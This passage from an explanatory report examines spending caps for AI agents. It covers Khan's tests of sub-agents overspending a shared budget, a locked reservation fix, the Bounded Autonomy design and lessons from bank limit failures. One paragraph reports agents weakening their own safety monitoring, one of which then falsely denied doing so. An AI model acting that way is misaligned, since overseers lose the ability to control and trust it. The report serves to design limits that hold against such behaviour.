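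Even the figure of 63 is slightly uncertain. A second person who classified the reports independently usually agreed with Khan (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the categories they used differed slightly from the four above. Agreement on what had caused each overrun was much lower, at 0.44.

The documented losses are modest. The largest was about $2,150, far less than the $47,000 bill that two agents ran up according to a second-hand story. One user of Claude Code lost $235 in four days. Developers often fixed a fault within days of a report, but by then at least one user had lost money.

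Khan also tested a case in which three sub-agents share a $60 budget and each needs to make a $23 call to an AI model. The real amounts were fractions of a cent and are multiplied by 100,000 here.

1. Each sub-agent checks the budget and sees $60 unspent.
2. All three start their calls before any of them has recorded its cost.
3. Together they spend $69.

This happened in all 30 runs. Khan then added a lock, which lets only one sub-agent use the budget at a time and makes it reserve money before the call. The first sub-agent reserved $31, a cautious estimate of the cost. That left $29, too little for the others, so the software refused them. With the lock, none of the 30 runs went over budget.

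The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they amount to one demonstration, as Khan acknowledges. The sub-agents will overspend whenever three calls together cost more than the budget and nothing makes the sub-agents take turns. In a separate set of 160 tests with more variation between runs, Khan's software never exceeded the cap.

The same fault would defeat a family allowance, in which an agent and its sub-agents share $5,000. If an agent and five sub-agents all checked the allowance at the same moment and each placed a $2,000 order, they would spend $12,000. Counting their spending together doesn't prevent this if the software adds it up only after the orders are placed.

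Khan's solution uses the programming language Rust, in which a program that shares a budget unsafely will not compile. An ordinary counter with a proper lock worked just as well, but with Khan's version a programmer can't forget the lock.

Many existing controls have a simpler weakness, which is that they don't check the cost before each call. Khan tested five of them on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a budget of two cents. Three limited the number of steps rather than the cost, and two added up the cost only after each call. All five went over budget in every run, while Khan's software, which checks before each call, never did. An extra call hardly matters when the budget is two cents, but the same weakness could let an agent make an extra purchase that costs the company $5,000.

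### What a safe cap costs

To guarantee that spending stays under a cap, software has to reserve the most that each call might cost. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost on average. Suppose an agent has a budget of $100 and each call costs $5. The software would set aside $20 to $30 per call until the bill arrived, so only three to five calls could run at once instead of 20.

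The software releases the unused money after each call, but some of the budget can still end up unspent. In a live test with a five-cent cap, the agent had completed 22 of 40 tasks and spent just over four cents when the software refused the rest. Without a cap, all 40 tasks would have cost about 7.3 cents.

When Khan counted each request's tokens exactly, the reservation fell to roughly the actual cost, but each call took about one to two seconds longer. Purchases should be easier to cap than compute because an agent usually knows the price before it orders. The company could reserve that price, plus perhaps a little for delivery.

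Khan's method has a more serious gap. Some AI models generate hidden reasoning text before they answer, and providers charge for this text even when it exceeds the maximum length the user set. The software then can't calculate the most a call might cost. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own controls, which work outside the operator's software, as a provider's monthly spending cap does.

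*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the agent from controlling its own budget. Separate software keeps the accounts, and every call to a model or tool must pass through it. Each part of a task gets one allowance of tokens, which the agent can't renew by retrying or changing its plan. If the allowance runs out, the agent may be able to continue with tokens from a shared recovery pool, but nobody can refill that pool during the task.

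The design is meant to defend against malicious web pages or tools that trick an agent into wasting tokens. Chen and colleagues report that it kept total use within bounds in their experiments. It depends on the agent having no other route to a model or tool, so a stray access key like the one at PocketOS could let the agent bypass it.

### Features of limits that held

These cases don't show how often limits hold. Investigators wrote about the four financial firms because something had gone badly wrong, and Khan searched for overruns. The Citigroup error is more informative because one order triggered both warnings and hard blocks within minutes. The trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed, but the hard blocks immediately stopped more than half of the order. This is good evidence for limits that automatically block an action before it happens.

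Automatic limits also have to be ones that the people or agents they restrict cannot remove or get others to remove. The LME's price bands worked until traders asked for exceptions from staff who could switch them off. An AI agent may disable a limit itself. In October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

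This is another reason to have the bank enforce a spending ceiling. People who gain from a higher ceiling should also not be able to raise it. At the purchasing company, that includes the manager whose bonus depends on fast deliveries.

It probably also helps if waiving a limit has unwelcome consequences for those who waive it, although the evidence for this is more indirect. None of the four firms had set such consequences beforehand, so there is no successful case to compare them with. But at Credit Suisse, enforcing the limits meant a difficult conversation with a valuable client, while waiting another month had no visible downside. The delay also made enforcement harder, because Archegos's positions kept growing and by February 2021 the bank would have had to ask for $3 billion at once.

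No company can forbid exceptions altogether, because a hard stop will eventually block something urgent. Requiring a second person to approve exceptions may not be enough, since Credit Suisse's risk department was independent of the business side and still agreed to the milder test.

A better approach, based on the recovery pool, is to limit the exceptions too. The purchasing company could set aside $50,000 a month (an invented figure) for orders above the ceiling. Somebody outside the purchasing department would approve each order, and the permission would expire the same day. If the pool was empty by the 20th, a person would have to place any further urgent orders by hand until the end of the month. A manager who knew the pool was finite would have a reason to save it for real emergencies.

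The company can test fairly easily whether its ceiling works. It could have several agents simultaneously place orders that together exceed the ceiling by $1, and see whether the bank refuses the last one. It could also have somebody phone the night staff unannounced and ask them to lift the ceiling for an urgent delivery.
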